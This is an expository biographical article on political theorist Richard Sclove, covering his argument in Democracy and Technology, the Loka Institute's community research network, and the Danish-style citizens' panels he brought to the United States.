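# Richard Sclove: a career in the democratic control of technology

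## Education and early career: from nuclear engineering to political theory

Richard Sclove is an American political theorist and advocate whose career centres on the claim that people who live with a technology's effects are entitled to a say in choosing and shaping it. He trained as a nuclear engineer before turning to political theory, wrote the book *Democracy and Technology* (1995), and founded the Loka Institute, a small non-profit organisation in Amherst, Massachusetts, that presses for public influence over research and technology. Many theorists have defended some version of his claim, but Sclove's career matters mostly because he also tried to build institutions that would act on it. In 1997 he initiated the first American version of a Danish procedure in which about 15 ordinary citizens study a technical issue, question experts in public and write a report. He later helped to found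 ECAST (Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology), a national network for running similar exercises.

### Technology assessment and its participatory form

Sclove's field is technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's wider consequences to inform decisions about it. Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, uses the private car to explain why such study matters. The car gave Americans the mobility they expected, but it also brought traffic jams, air pollution, sprawling suburbs, tens of thousands of road deaths a year and a dependence on imported oil. Assessment is meant to identify such effects early enough for people to act on them. No assessment agency existed when the United States built its highway system, but Sclove thinks people could have foreseen the effects and steered the system differently. European countries chose a different mix of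 transport, and the American critic Lewis Mumford was writing about technology's social effects at the time.

Experts do most technology assessment, often with advice from stakeholders (organised groups with an interest in the outcome, such as companies, unions and campaign groups). In participatory technology assessment, laypeople study and discuss the issue, then form and publish their own judgment. Laypeople are ordinary citizens who are not experts on the issue and do not represent any organised interest in it. For example, a bus driver with no special connection to factory robots who spends a few weekends reading about them before helping to write a report is a layperson, while a trade unionist who speaks for her union at a hearing on them is a stakeholder.

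The best-known institution in the field was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technology. Congress authorised it in 1972 and closed it in 1995. From 1980, it produced 20 to 30 assessments a year on an annual budget of about $31 million, adjusted for inflation. Sclove admired much of that work but later criticised the agency for never developing a way to include laypeople's informed views.

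### Hampshire, MIT and Washington

Sclove became interested in the democratic control of technology through nuclear power. In a 1996 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Living Democracy*, he described himself as a "techno nerd" in high school and said that wherever he tried to go to college, someone tried to build a nuclear plant next door, and the nearby communities were unenthusiastic. He began to wonder, "why is this being imposed on people who don't have any say in it?"

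In 1996, Sclove placed all this "15 or 20 years ago", or between 1976 and 1981, but in the same conversation he said he was an undergraduate in the early 1970s. Either his involvement with the plants continued into graduate school or he was rounding. His published biographies list his degrees without years, so the early 1970s is the only date he has given for his studies.

Sclove carried a question about authority from nuclear engineering into political theory. An engineer can estimate how likely a proposed reactor is to fail and what its electricity will cost. But even if the plant is safe and cheap, the people next door may still ask who decided that they should live beside it, and an engineer can't answer that by calculation.

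A critic could reply that residents already have a say because they elect the governments that license power plants. Sclove accepted representation in principle. In 2010 he wrote that laypeople are entitled to "direct participation or effective representation" in decisions about technology, so the reply depends on whether elected governments represent residents effectively. In the 1996 interview he said that business, the military and elite academic scientists pretty much determined American policy on science and technology, with nobody representing workers or people in ordinary communities. If he was right, voting for a member of Congress gave residents very little influence over a reactor. A critic could still accept his principle but think his view of the system was too bleak.

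His first degree was a B.A. in environmental studies from Hampshire College in Massachusetts. *Richard Sclove*, a short biography from the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University, describes the college as "experimental and interdisciplinary". Sclove told Democracy Now! that he chose the subject because he worried about nuclear plants and the communities around them. He recalled that science students at the time still thought they were pursuing truth, a belief that struck him as quaint by 1996. Students now watched their professors start companies, he said. He did not think this was entirely bad, but he said universities were losing their independence as judges of what new technology does to society.

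He then "talked [his] way into" the nuclear engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and took an M.S. there. He joked that it was "in effect, a master's degree in anti-nuclear engineering". This was a sensible plan for a critic, because someone who objects to a reactor but cannot follow the technical case for it has to take the experts' word on most of what matters.

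The training probably also shaped how he thought about technology, though he has not spelled this out. A person who has studied reactors knows that there are many ways to build one. Decades later, when Sclove gave four examples of American technologies that had become entrenched and were at least arguably poor choices for society, he included the light water reactor, the common type that uses ordinary water as its coolant. He objected that the country had adopted this design when engineers already knew of safer reactors and fuel cycles; he did not object there to nuclear power as a whole. An engineer sees nuclear power as a series of choices that somebody made, rather than as the single thing an outsider accepts or refuses. Sclove came to think about technology in general this way. In the interview he objected that its greatest enthusiasts and its most extreme opponents both treat it as a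 "seamless juggernaut", which leaves everyone else with nothing to decide.

After MIT he worked on energy policy "for a while in Washington", but he did not name his employer or give the years. In May 1982 he published "Decision-Making in a Democracy" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that scientists founded after the Second World War to discuss nuclear dangers. His chapter "Energy policy and democratic theory" appeared in Zinberg's *Uncertain power* (1983), a collection on the struggle for a national energy policy. Other contributors wrote about the failure of consensus, the value of a human life and the neglect of social risks in energy policymaking. So by 1983 at the latest he was writing about energy as a problem for democratic theory, alongside others who already doubted whether technical analysis alone could settle energy policy.

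### The doctorate and the two fellowships

Sclove returned to MIT for a doctorate in political science. He told Democracy Now! that he wanted to work on "how to democratize decisions about science and technology", a general form of the nuclear-plant question. His later biographies also give the field as political science, but the author's note to a 1989 article of his calls the degree a Ph.D. in political philosophy. The second label describes his interests better, because he wanted to know what a democracy owes its citizens when a decision concerns technology, and whether the usual exemption of technology from democratic control is justified, while much of political science explains how governments reach decisions.

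Sclove then held the Ciriacy-Wantrup Fellowship, a postdoctoral fellowship in economics, at the University of California at Berkeley. He also held the Copeland Fellowship at Amherst College. His biographies don't give dates for either fellowship. According to the 1989 note, he had all three degrees and was executive director of the Loka Institute by that spring.

Sclove's time in economics makes more sense in light of what he argued against. In the 1996 interview he said that economic considerations dominate most decisions about technology, and that these usually amount to "narrowly conceived costs and benefits", which leave out spillover effects. The textbook remedy for spillovers such as pollution is to put a price on the damage and include it in the cost. Sclove was concerned with damage that is harder to price, as when a convenient and profitable technology weakens a community's ability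 to govern itself. He held that democracy should come first because people need it to decide what else matters to them, including which costs to count and how heavily to weigh them. This ordering does not specify how much convenience a society should give up for a small gain in self-government. He worked out the argument at length in *Democracy and Technology*.

### Frederick Soddy's warning of atomic war

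Sclove (1989) returned to nuclear energy as a historian in the article *From Alchemy to Atomic War*. He asked how the British chemist Frederick Soddy (1877–1956) had been able to warn the public about atomic weapons in 1915, more than twenty years before the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. Most people suppose that awareness of atomic energy's social consequences began with that discovery and grew after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Sclove's subtitle calls Soddy's warning a "technology assessment", in quotation marks because Soddy had no technology assessment institution behind him.

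Sclove argued that scientific knowledge alone cannot explain Soddy's commitment to working out what that knowledge meant for society, because many other scientists had the same knowledge and none became as committed. Soddy also needed emotional involvement, imagination and political awareness, and he drew on sources far outside the laboratory.

One of them was alchemy, the old attempt to turn base metals into gold. In 1900 Soddy took a post at McGill University in Montreal, where he lectured on the history of chemistry and dismissed alchemy as a "mental aberration". Then he learned from the university's physicists that atoms might have parts, and that heavy and light elements might be evolving from one another inside stars. He changed his mind and wrote an unpublished essay, "Alchemy and Chemistry", in which he made the transmutation of elements the ultimate goal of his science. In October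 1901 he began to work with the physicist Ernest Rutherford on a gas that the element thorium gives off. He concluded that thorium was turning into something else.

Earlier historians had assumed that Soddy wrote the essay after this discovery. Sclove dated it weeks or months earlier, but admitted that his evidence was "not conclusive". In his interpretation, alchemy helped Soddy to see what thorium was doing, and transmutation became a personal quest because Soddy had chosen the goal himself. The order of events matters a good deal for the origins of the discovery, but less for the warning of 1915, which has other, better documented causes.

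At first Soddy expected only good from the atom. By 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde had found that atomic disintegration releases about a million times as much energy as an equal weight of any known chemical fuel or explosive. Soddy came to believe that people would one day control the process, and Britain's worries about its coal supply made the prospect more attractive. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1908) he described a race that could thaw the poles and turn deserts into gardens. He partly had the past in mind, because the alchemists' symbol of a serpent eating its own tail had led him to speculate that a forgotten civilisation once mastered atomic energy and then destroyed itself through a single mistake.

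The novelist H. G. Wells read the book in 1913 and based a novel on it, *The World Set Free*. Wells added the social history that Soddy lacked. In the story, a scientist learns to control atomic energy in 1933, industrial use of it throws the economy into turmoil, and in the late 1950s aircraft drop "atomic bombs" that destroy more than two hundred cities. The survivors set up a utopian world government. Soddy read and praised the novel. Sclove thinks Soddy accepted the war as plausible and quietly rejected the happy ending.

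Soddy had become interested in politics at his father-in-law's house in Glasgow, and during the First World War he saw governments turn useful discoveries into weapons. Before the war, industry had fixed nitrogen from the air to replace scarce natural fertilisers, and the same process now supplied explosives. In November 1915 he asked an audience of the Independent Labour Party in Aberdeen to imagine that people could release the energy of radioactive material as fast as they pleased. A pound of it might do the work of 150 tons of coal or 150 tons of dynamite. He also rejected the idea that a terrible enough weapon would end war, because science had already produced terrible weapons and the war was still going on.

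Sclove described the younger Soddy as essentially a "technological determinist", someone who assumes that a technology produces its social results automatically. Soddy learned from the war that social setting strongly shapes which technologies people design and choose, and how they use them. This was close to Sclove's own concern. If a technology's results depend on its social setting, forecasting them requires knowledge of society as well as physics, and physicists have no special claim to knowledge of society.

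The story is limited evidence about forecasting in general, because it is one case and Sclove picked a man whose warning came true. Soddy imagined a lost atomic civilisation as well as atomic war, and nothing in 1915 showed which idea was the insight. Some of the psychology is guesswork, as when Sclove links the visionary last chapter of the 1908 book to Soddy's marriage that year, and he labelled part of it as surmise. He presented his lessons for modern technology assessment as hypotheses, which is about as much as one case can support.

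Soddy's case also concerns an expert. It suggests that a scientist needed more than science to see what was coming, but it does not by itself show that laypeople should take part in assessment. Sclove later argued for their participation in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, on the grounds that citizens bring life experience and social knowledge that experts omit or undervalue. This gave him an argument from knowledge as well as one from rights. The residents beside the nuclear plants had a right to be heard even if they knew nothing that the engineers did not. The argument from knowledge, which Soddy's story supports, can be tested, since laypeople might add very little.

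Soddy understood that once atomic power became available it might be too late to prevent its use in war, so he spent decades trying to warn people. He wrote on politics for the journal *Nature*, and in 1935 he led an unsuccessful attempt to democratise the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. His unorthodox theories about money and economics damaged his credibility, and his warnings had less effect than he had hoped. Meanwhile, some of the scientists who went on to develop the atomic bomb read Wells's novel.

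## The argument of "Democracy and Technology"

*Democracy and Technology* opens in Ibieca, a village in north-eastern Spain. In the early 1970s running water reached its houses, and families no longer had to fetch it from the village fountain. They gradually bought washing machines, and fewer women went to the public washbasin to scrub clothes and talk. People in Ibieca had reasonably wanted water indoors, but nobody had chosen to lose two of the village's busiest meeting places.

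Sclove (1995), in *Democracy and Technology*, argued that computers, cars, machine tools, hybrid crops and nuclear reactors also have social costs that engineers, manufacturers and policy makers rarely take into account. The American Political Science Association gave the book its 1996 Don K. Price Award, as the best of the year on science, technology and politics. Its argument has four steps:

1. Technologies shape social and political relations, much as laws do.
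2. Citizens of a democracy are entitled to a say in whatever shapes those relations.
3. So they are entitled to a say in technology.
4. Preserving the conditions of democracy comes before ordinary costs and benefits.

The argument for the entitlement relies heavily on the comparison with law, and anyone who accepts that comparison will find the entitlement hard to deny. The claim that democracy should take priority is separate and more ambitious.

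### Technologies as a kind of law

The political theorist Langdon Winner had already made this comparison in 1977, when he wrote that "technology in a true sense is legislation" (quoted in Brown, 2007, *Can technologies represent their publics?*). Winner wanted engineers and planners to open their work, as far as possible, to the people who would live with the results. According to Foltz, in *Increasing Public Participation in Science and Technology Policy*, Sclove combined Winner's philosophy with Benjamin Barber's "strong democracy", in which citizens keep debating and deciding public questions between elections. Foltz thought earlier critics of technology supplied only a starting point, and that Sclove went on to ask what people should do.

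Suppose a town council wants to stop people gathering in the main street. It could disperse them by passing a by-law against loitering or by widening the street to let fast traffic through. Residents would argue about the by-law at a public meeting, and a court might strike it down. But if the council widened the street, it would present the change as a transport improvement, and people would argue about journey times instead.

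Sclove called this sort of influence structural. A structural effect is a change that a technology helps to make in how people relate to and govern one another, such as who meets whom or who decides. P2P Foundation's *Technology and the Commons* explains that Sclove distinguished it from the technology's intended use, which he called the "focal" effect. A telephone's focal effect is to let people talk at a distance. Structural effects also differ from the health and environmental damage that regulators usually look for. Car exhaust harms people's lungs, and would do so just as much if they lived alone. Traffic has a structural effect when it makes a street too dangerous to stand about in, so that neighbours meet less.

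Sclove did not think that technologies alone determine social life. In a review of the book, Doughty (1998) praised it for rejecting both the idea that technology is neutral and the idea that it determines everything. Sclove argued that these mistaken ideas make technologies more influential, because people who believe either one don't notice the influence.

Unlike obeying the law, buying a car is voluntary. In 2010 Sclove answered this kind of objection with a story about lawnmowers. A suburban resident decides against a power mower because of the noise. Then a few neighbours buy them. Since he now hears the noise anyway, he buys one too for the convenience, and the quiet neighbourhood becomes loud. Everybody chose freely, but perhaps nobody wanted the result. Cyclists are worse off still, because other people's cars make riding dangerous. Many purchases, such as a toaster, put no such pressure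 on neighbours, but shopping is a poor substitute for voting when a product changes a place that people share.

Sclove called this the "tacit politics" of the market. In a passage from the book that Elon University reproduces in a database of early predictions about the internet, he set it beside the "covert politics" of company headquarters and government bureaucracies. He wanted open politics instead. "No innovation without participation," he wrote in the *Washington Post*, a line Beth Simone Noveck recalled when she interviewed him twenty-five years after the book was published.

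But citizens elect representatives to write most laws. Brown complains that calls for public participation in technology seldom consider this, and argues that citizens can safely leave experts considerable discretion, provided that laypeople inform the work, the public scrutinises it and formal procedures hold the experts to account. Sclove could have accepted most of that, since he allowed for effective representation as well as direct participation. The comparison with law supports giving the public some kind of say in technology, but doesn't show that laypeople have to exercise it in person.

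### Cars, air conditioning and television

Sclove's main American example is a combination of ordinary machines. He used it in *Democratizing Technology* (Sclove 1994) and was still using a version of it in 2010.

Before cars, air conditioning and television, families had good reasons to sit outside on a hot evening, because the house was stifling, there was little to do in it, and the neighbours were out too. Cars then made the street noisy and dangerous, while air conditioning and television made the house more comfortable and entertaining. As people moved indoors, those who still sat outside had fewer neighbours to talk to, which gave them another reason to go in.

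Many Americans told Sclove they missed this kind of company. He told Democracy Now! that people also need face-to-face contact to know their neighbours and govern their communities. Residents who have never spoken to each other will find it harder to organise against a bad landlord or agree on what the school needs.

An assessment of any one machine could easily miss all this. In 2010 Sclove imagined a committee of stakeholders advising such a study early enough to matter. The consumer representative asks about cost, convenience and safety. The union representative asks about wages and job security, the environmentalist asks about air pollution, and the estate agents' representative worries about heavy-handed zoning. These concerns are sensible, but nobody on the committee is likely to point out that neighbours might stop talking to one another.

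Sclove called the example "quasi-hypothetical", which seems fair. American neighbours probably had other reasons to see less of each other, such as the growing number of women working outside the home. He did not try to separate the causes, but his argument requires only that the machines contributed.

It is much less clear that anyone could have foreseen the effect. In 1994 Sclove proposed that Congress require social- and political-impact statements before a major innovation or a large power plant went ahead, just as federal agencies already had to prepare environmental ones. Where the consequences were especially hard to predict, he proposed voluntary social trials, in which researchers would set up several local pilot projects, each with a different bundle of electronic services, and compare the effects on social life. He told Democracy Now! that telecommunications companies already ran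 market trials before investing tens of billions of dollars, so an independent social evaluation would add very little to the cost. He thought this was economically feasible but politically improbable until a popular movement insisted on it.

A one-year trial could show that households with a new service go out less, but not what would happen if every street had the service, or how it would interact with later inventions. A trial would probably have missed Sclove's own best example, the decline of neighbourhood life, because that happened over decades and through several technologies at once.

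### The water supply and the loss of local power

Another of Sclove's cases concerns political power. In the late nineteenth century, epidemics of typhoid and other diseases struck American cities, and public health experts traced them to drinking water contaminated with sewage. Either local or state governments could have taken charge of the clean-up, but it was state governments that began to act, appointing new regional authorities to manage water and sewage. Public health improved greatly, but towns lost much of their control.

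Control over roads, ports, energy and telephones also moved from towns to state and national politics. Sclove argued that this changed who could influence decisions. Workers and other ordinary residents could often get a hearing in their own town, but generally only wealthy businesses and individuals had the resources to be heard in state and national politics. He thought this fundamentally changed the country's political structure, and that Americans had made the change without the deliberation they would normally expect beforehand.

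Sclove said that other technical and institutional arrangements available at the time would have protected health without the loss of local democracy. His criticism depends heavily on that claim, because an authority that gets rid of typhoid otherwise seems worth the loss of autonomy. The case also fits the comparison between technology and law less well than the road through the town does. State governments appointed the regional authorities, so much of the loss of local control came from actual laws rather than from the pipes.

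Local control is harder to defend when towns share a river. If one town empties its sewers into the water that another town drinks, the people downstream live with the effects, and by Sclove's principle they are entitled to a say. The upstream council does not answer to them, but a regional body could.

### Putting democracy first

Sclove argued in the book that a revived democratic politics should replace conventional economic reasoning as the basis for decisions about technology, because people need democracy to decide what else matters. Foltz traces the moral side of this argument to Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. For Sclove, technology is only a means to human ends, and the cheapest product may not serve those ends best.

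Sclove argued in 2010 that no assessment is free of values. Efficiency, convenience and economic growth are values too, but analysts in Washington share them so widely that they stop noticing them. This is a good reply to an economist who might object that cost-benefit analysis is neutral and that Sclove wants to bring his politics into it, but it doesn't establish that democracy should outrank other values. By then Sclove was stating that priority more cautiously, saying that the structural conditions of democracy should "at least arguably" be a first-order consideration.

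To make the priority usable, the book offers a set of design criteria for democratic technologies. Foltz describes them as a series of questions about community, the workplace, politics and the survival of social structures. The main ones ask whether a technology:

- supports cooperation and community life;
- leaves people able to govern the place where they live;
- gives power to people who lack it, rather than adding to the power of those who already have it;
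- avoids encouraging dehumanising or distorted beliefs;
- is compatible with a sustainable future.

Sharing power and local self-government can conflict. A hypothetical online network in the 1990s might link wheelchair users in several hundred American towns. Each town has only a handful of members, too few to persuade a bus company, but together they can campaign for buses with ramps. Sclove admired this kind of campaign. In 1994 he wrote that lobbying by disabled people had proved that public transport could take a wheelchair, a pram or a shopping trolley, whatever its designers had claimed. The network therefore does well on sharing power but looks worse on local self-government, because members may spend their evenings on a national campaign instead of at town meetings.

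By the book's criterion, however, involvement in a scattered network breaches local self-government only if it grows enough to "subvert a collective capacity to govern the locales people physically inhabit", as quoted by Elon University. A few evenings a month would hardly do that, and ramps might get some members to the town hall for the first time, so the network meets the criterion. But the criterion doesn't specify how much involvement is too much, and a network that absorbed most of a town's active citizens would be much harder to judge.

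Somebody also has to choose the criteria. Foltz objected that if participation is the key, the structure of a participatory society must come out of that participation, and a theorist cannot set it beforehand. The abstract of a research grant to Sclove, on Grantome, partly answers this objection by calling his criteria "contestable" and leaving democratic processes to refine them. It also explains that he wanted criteria as well as procedures because a democratic process may still produce technologies that weaken democracy. For example, the people of Ibieca would surely have chosen plumbing in a fair vote.

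Citizens may rewrite the criteria, but Sclove still has a problem if a well-informed majority prefers cheap goods to self-government. He must either overrule the majority or give up the priority of democracy. The same difficulty arises when a constitution prevents certain rights from being voted away, and Sclove is not unusual in having no tidy solution.

### The internet in the 1990s

Online networks offered a test of these ideas when the book came out. In 1992 Sclove had told *The Christian Science Monitor* that new campaign technologies offered "ambiguous promises" and were neither Big Brother nor a cure for democracy's problems. He used the internet a great deal for political organising. He told Democracy Now! that it could be constructive as a complement to a strong face-to-face social life, but he objected to it as a replacement, with people connected to others in "some abstract way"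 while they spent their lives alone in front of a screen.

Georgetown University's *Anti-Utopianism* summarises the book's reasons for doubt. People who meet through a screen lose some of the unspoken context of meeting in person. Screens encourage passivity, and because anyone can leave an online group at once, shallow ties may replace lasting ones. Someone absorbed in distant friendships still lives among neighbours, but may grow indifferent to them. This mattered politically to Sclove because formal political power is organised by territory. He thought a community's boundaries should normally match, at least roughly, those within which people can hold their government to account. He also feared that well-connected people would lobby senators online while their poorer neighbours were left out.

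He was also wary of electronic town meetings, which he thought would sacrifice intimacy and make it easier for elites to manipulate the public. But he acknowledged that some of the new technologies might create a "virtual commons", according to a review by Scott London that Elon University excerpts.

Sclove's most specific forecast was economic. Walmart had built stores outside towns, and shops in the centre had closed. In 1996, when online shopping had barely begun, Sclove predicted a "cybernetic Walmart effect", in which online commerce would draw money out of local economies in the same way. Towns would then lose businesses that local democratic institutions could influence, and some of their civic life. Online shopping has since taken an enormous amount of trade from local shops. It is much harder to tell how far this has weakened local self-government, which mattered most to his theory.

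When the interviewer pointed out that most internet users were white men, Sclove said that access was the longer-run issue. In the short run, he was more concerned about the system itself, which companies were inventing for people, for profit.

### Choosing between technologies

Sclove complained that enthusiasts and all-out opponents both treat technology as a juggernaut. In the same interview he gave as examples Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House of Representatives and a self-described futurist, and the Unabomber, who had sent bombs to scientists and others he associated with modern technology. As Sclove put it, Gingrich thought people should love the whole thing and adapt to it, while an extreme opponent hated the whole thing and wanted to blow it apart. Both positions are fatalistic because they ignore the institutions that decide which technologies to develop.

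The Old Order Amish are the book's best-known example of a community that chooses its technologies. As Foltz notes, they have adopted some modern technologies that strengthen their community and refused others that would harm it, though outsiders often suppose they reject all of them. Most American towns could not simply copy the Amish, who share a religion and already agree on much about how to live. Doughty points to secular examples in the book, including cooperative networks of small manufacturers in northern Italy and a non-profit centre for neighbourhood technology in Chicago.

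These are small or medium-sized cases, and the criteria seem to favour small communities. Westhues (1996), in *Review of Richard E. Sclove, Democracy and Technology*, praised the book as in a sense an updated version of E. F. Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful*. But one town cannot oversee an aircraft industry, and a close community is not always fair. In Ibieca, for example, the washbasin brought women together because they had to do the laundry by hand.

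Foltz had almost the opposite complaint. He thought Sclove made a brilliant case for local community and then spoiled it with a vast plan for national governments and international business, when he should have stayed at the local level. This seems wrong, because a town on its own can do little about a multinational company or a regional water authority. To deal with the problem of scale, Sclove proposed that big companies and states should, at a minimum, become federations of "quasi-autonomous, democratic divisions and subsidiaries". He recognised that firms then decentralising for business reasons were not necessarily becoming more democratic. A federation would give each town a part in larger decisions, but somebody would still have to settle disputes between towns, for example when the town upstream votes to keep its sewer.

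## The Loka Institute: community research and citizens' panels

Sclove's book proposed turning big companies into federations, which was far beyond the power of any small organisation. At the Loka Institute, which he had founded by 1989, he worked on cheaper institutions that a university or foundation could set up without waiting for Congress. The two he promoted most were research centres that take their questions from local people, and panels of citizens who judge a technology before politicians decide about it.

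The institute's name comes from a Sanskrit word for the unity or connectedness of the worlds, according to On the Wilderside's *The Loka Institute*. Sclove told Democracy Now! that everybody pays for science and technology through taxes and purchases, and that Loka proposed institutions to give people some influence in return.

The Loka Institute worked largely by email. By 1997 its bulletin, the *Loka Alert*, went to about 9,000 people. Sclove also founded FASTnet, the Federation of Activists on Science and Technology Network, an online discussion list for campaigners. When researchers posted a survey on FASTnet and one other list in autumn 1997, they got only twelve replies.

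Loka had little money. The MacArthur Foundation's grant record, *Loka Institute*, lists $50,000 in 1996 for a Technology and Democracy Project and $100,000 in 1998 for two years of general running costs. That was enough for perhaps one salary, so Loka needed partners for ambitious projects.

### Research that starts with residents

In the late 1970s, children in Woburn, Massachusetts, were contracting leukaemia at an alarming rate. In *Community-Based Research*, first published in 1998, Sclove and Scammell (2007) described how Anne Anderson, whose son had the disease, met other affected families by chance and began gathering information about sick children. She suspected the town's water, but state officials turned down her request to test it.

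The families started their own epidemiological research, and scientists at the Harvard School of Public Health did crucial work with them. They established that Woburn had a cluster of cases and linked it to industrial carcinogens in the water supply. The families sued the companies and settled out of court for $8 million. The case also helped bring about the renewal of Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites.

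Sclove and Scammell used Woburn to show what community-based research can accomplish. Such research addresses questions set by residents, workers or local groups, and is done with or for them. A less dramatic case from another Massachusetts town is at least as good an argument for the method. Raloff (1998) reported in *Democratizing Science* that residents there felt they were going to too many funerals, and thought that most of the dead had lived downstream of a landfill containing industrial waste. Volunteers who called themselves the "Death Squad" went through the town's death records and noted the address of everyone who had died of cancer since 1969. Richard Clapp, who ran a small research centre in Boston, helped one of the volunteers, a retired engineer, analyse the data on his home computer. They found no excess of leukaemia deaths around the landfill.

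Nobody won a settlement, but the residents had reason to believe the answer because they had collected the data themselves. Community-based research would be hard to distinguish from campaigning if it only ever confirmed people's suspicions.

Dutch universities had made this sort of help routine. The first "science shop", a university office that takes research questions from the public, opened at Utrecht in 1974. In 1996 Sclove told Democracy Now! that the country's 13 universities had 50 such centres, which carried out about 2,500 studies a year for environmental groups, unions, local governments and others. To match that rate per person, the United States would have needed 42,000 studies a year. Two years later he and Scammell gave a lower figure for the Netherlands of about 2,000 inquiries.

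The shops were cheap to run because students did much of the research for university credit, supervised by staff who would have been supervising students anyway. Much of the research was modest, and a typical project at the chemistry shop in Groningen lasted about four weeks and was little more than a thorough literature search. But a local group may not be able to do such a search itself, and some projects had practical results. Dutch chemistry shops, for example, identified substitutes for harmful solvents that could be made from vegetable oil.

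Research done for one side of a dispute also has trouble convincing the other. Mount Saint Vincent University's *Third Annual Community Research Network Conference* (2000) describes a talk by a speaker from Groningen's economics centres. At first, the centres answered questions from community organisations and gave them the results, but critics usually dismissed the work as one-sided. So the centres began collecting data from all the stakeholders and presenting it to them together, which meant giving up some of the original aim of working for people without their own research staff.

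### The American network

In March 1995 Sclove described the Dutch centres in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* and challenged American educators to create something similar. Several dozen people wrote to say they already worked at something like a science shop. Most had been, he told Raloff, "virtually clueless to each other's existence". He followed up and compiled the first catalogue of American centres, with about 50 entries. The same year Loka launched the Community Research Network to connect them.

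In July 1998 Loka published *Community-Based Research in the United States*, with Sclove as senior author. It estimated that 50 to 60 American centres together spent about $10 million a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rise of The Street-Level Think Tank*. That was about one dollar in every 20,000 of the nearly $200 billion the country spent on research and development. Most of the centres were young and only loosely tied to a university. In some, scientists answered requests from local people or worked with communities around the country, while in a few the residents did the research themselves.

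One neighbourhood group in St Paul, Minnesota, wanted to know why a new industrial park with more than 5,000 jobs had not reduced local unemployment. It interviewed employers and others for three months and found that most entry-level jobs required a high school qualification and most jobseekers didn't have one. The group then persuaded the school department to open a course leading to an equivalent qualification.

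Sclove told Democracy Now! that the federal government was spending about $25 billion a year on national laboratories whose work was often irrelevant to people's concerns, and that the national laboratory system should be a community research network. He and Scammell pointed out that PepsiCo proposed to spend $50 million to reinvent its Doritos tortilla chip, five times what the whole country spent on community-based research.

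The Doritos comparison shows the country could afford more of this research, but doesn't explain why it paid for so little. Sclove blamed politics, because only the producers of science and technology had a voice in research policy. Daryl Chubin, a National Science Foundation official who sat on Loka's board, gave Raloff another reason that may matter as much. Community problems tend to be small and to cross several disciplines, while federal agencies prefer "big problems that come neatly packaged by discipline". If Chubin was right, putting citizens on the funding committees would not have helped unless the agencies also changed how they sorted applications.

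The network's organisers claimed in 2000 that projects, funding and participation had all more than doubled since 1996. At that year's conference, in Atlanta, one discussion group complained that the terminology of community-based research still came from the top down. The group also said that Loka, which existed to let communities set the agenda, should work with a more racially diverse group of people.

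According to CSPO, Sclove also helped to found the international Living Knowledge Network, which connects science shops and similar projects. The network was still active in May 2012, when its journal, Living Knowledge (2012), carried contributions from the network's fifth conference.

A science shop can only answer questions that someone has thought to ask. Woburn's parents knew that something was wrong, but the neighbours who began staying indoors to watch television had no reason to commission a study. Sclove turned to Denmark for a way to examine unnoticed effects like this, as well as technologies that hardly anyone has used yet.

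### How a consensus conference worked

The Danish Board of Technology, an agency attached to the Danish parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987. It adapted the idea from the US National Institutes of Health, which had been convening panels of medical experts since 1977 to settle disputed questions, beginning with breast cancer screening. The Danes gave the panel seats to laypeople and extended the topics well beyond medicine.

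Sclove described the procedure in 2010. The board chose a topic that was coming up in parliament, broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. It appointed a balanced steering committee, which might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher and a trade unionist. Then it advertised for volunteers in newspapers or sent invitations to a random sample of 2,000 people. Applicants wrote a one-page letter giving their background and reasons for applying. From the 100 to 200 replies, the board picked about 15 laypeople who roughly reflected the Danish population.

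The panel met for two weekends of preparation. At the first, a neutral facilitator helped the members discuss a background paper and begin drafting questions. The board used these questions to choose the experts, who included specialists in ethics or social science and stakeholder representatives. At the second weekend, the panel read more and refined the questions, and the experts then prepared answers in plain language.

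The public forum lasted four days and took place in the parliament building:

1. Each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions.
2. The panel cross-examined the experts together, looking for gaps and disagreements. The experts then left, and the panel began to write.
3. The panel finished its report, which ran to 15 to 30 pages. The board supplied secretaries and editors, but the laypeople controlled the content.
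4. The experts could correct plain factual errors but could not comment on the substance. The panel then presented its report at a national press conference.

The word "consensus" is a little misleading, because Danish panels often recorded points on which they could not agree. The board reasoned that a divided parliament still has to settle on one policy, so it was worth finding out whether a varied group of citizens could agree on one.

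A 1992 panel on genetically engineered animals neither endorsed nor rejected the technology as a whole. Its members worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals purely as objects, and that altered animals might displace wild species. But they saw no appreciable ecological danger in putting engineered cows in a fenced field.

According to Sclove, conferences in the late 1980s influenced parliament to limit the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, to keep genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and to ban the irradiation of all foods except dry spices. The biotechnology company Novo Nordisk also reconsidered its research strategy after one panel deplored redesigning animals to withstand industrial farming.

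These are impressive results for 15 volunteers, though parliament might have passed some of the laws anyway. Sclove's evidence about public opinion is harder to interpret. A 1991 European Commission study found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their country's biotechnology policies, but the board had also subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in those years, which reached far more people than the panels could.

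### The Boston panel of 1997

Sclove initiated the first American version, a "Citizens' Panel on Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy". Loka ran it with a student programme at Tufts University, *Technology Review* magazine, the Massachusetts Foundation for the Humanities and several other partners, on a budget of about $64,000. The National Science Foundation (1997) contributed $15,000 and called the project "exploratory and high risk", because a method that suited a small, homogeneous country might not work in a larger, more varied one. The organisers' two procedural goals were to show that non-expert Americans could deliberate as well as Europeans, and that others could easily repeat the process and build it into policymaking.

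Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, gives the fullest account of the panel. The organisers chose telecommunications partly because they thought it interested the media most. Student volunteers telephoned about 1,000 random numbers in greater Boston and found 125 possible participants, nine of whom joined the 15-person panel. The organisers found the other six through posters, community activists and local organisations, to get a better mix of race, age, education and computer use. Six of the 15 had no experience with computers. Each panellist received $100 a day for seven days' work, plus food and transport, and some said the transport was crucial.

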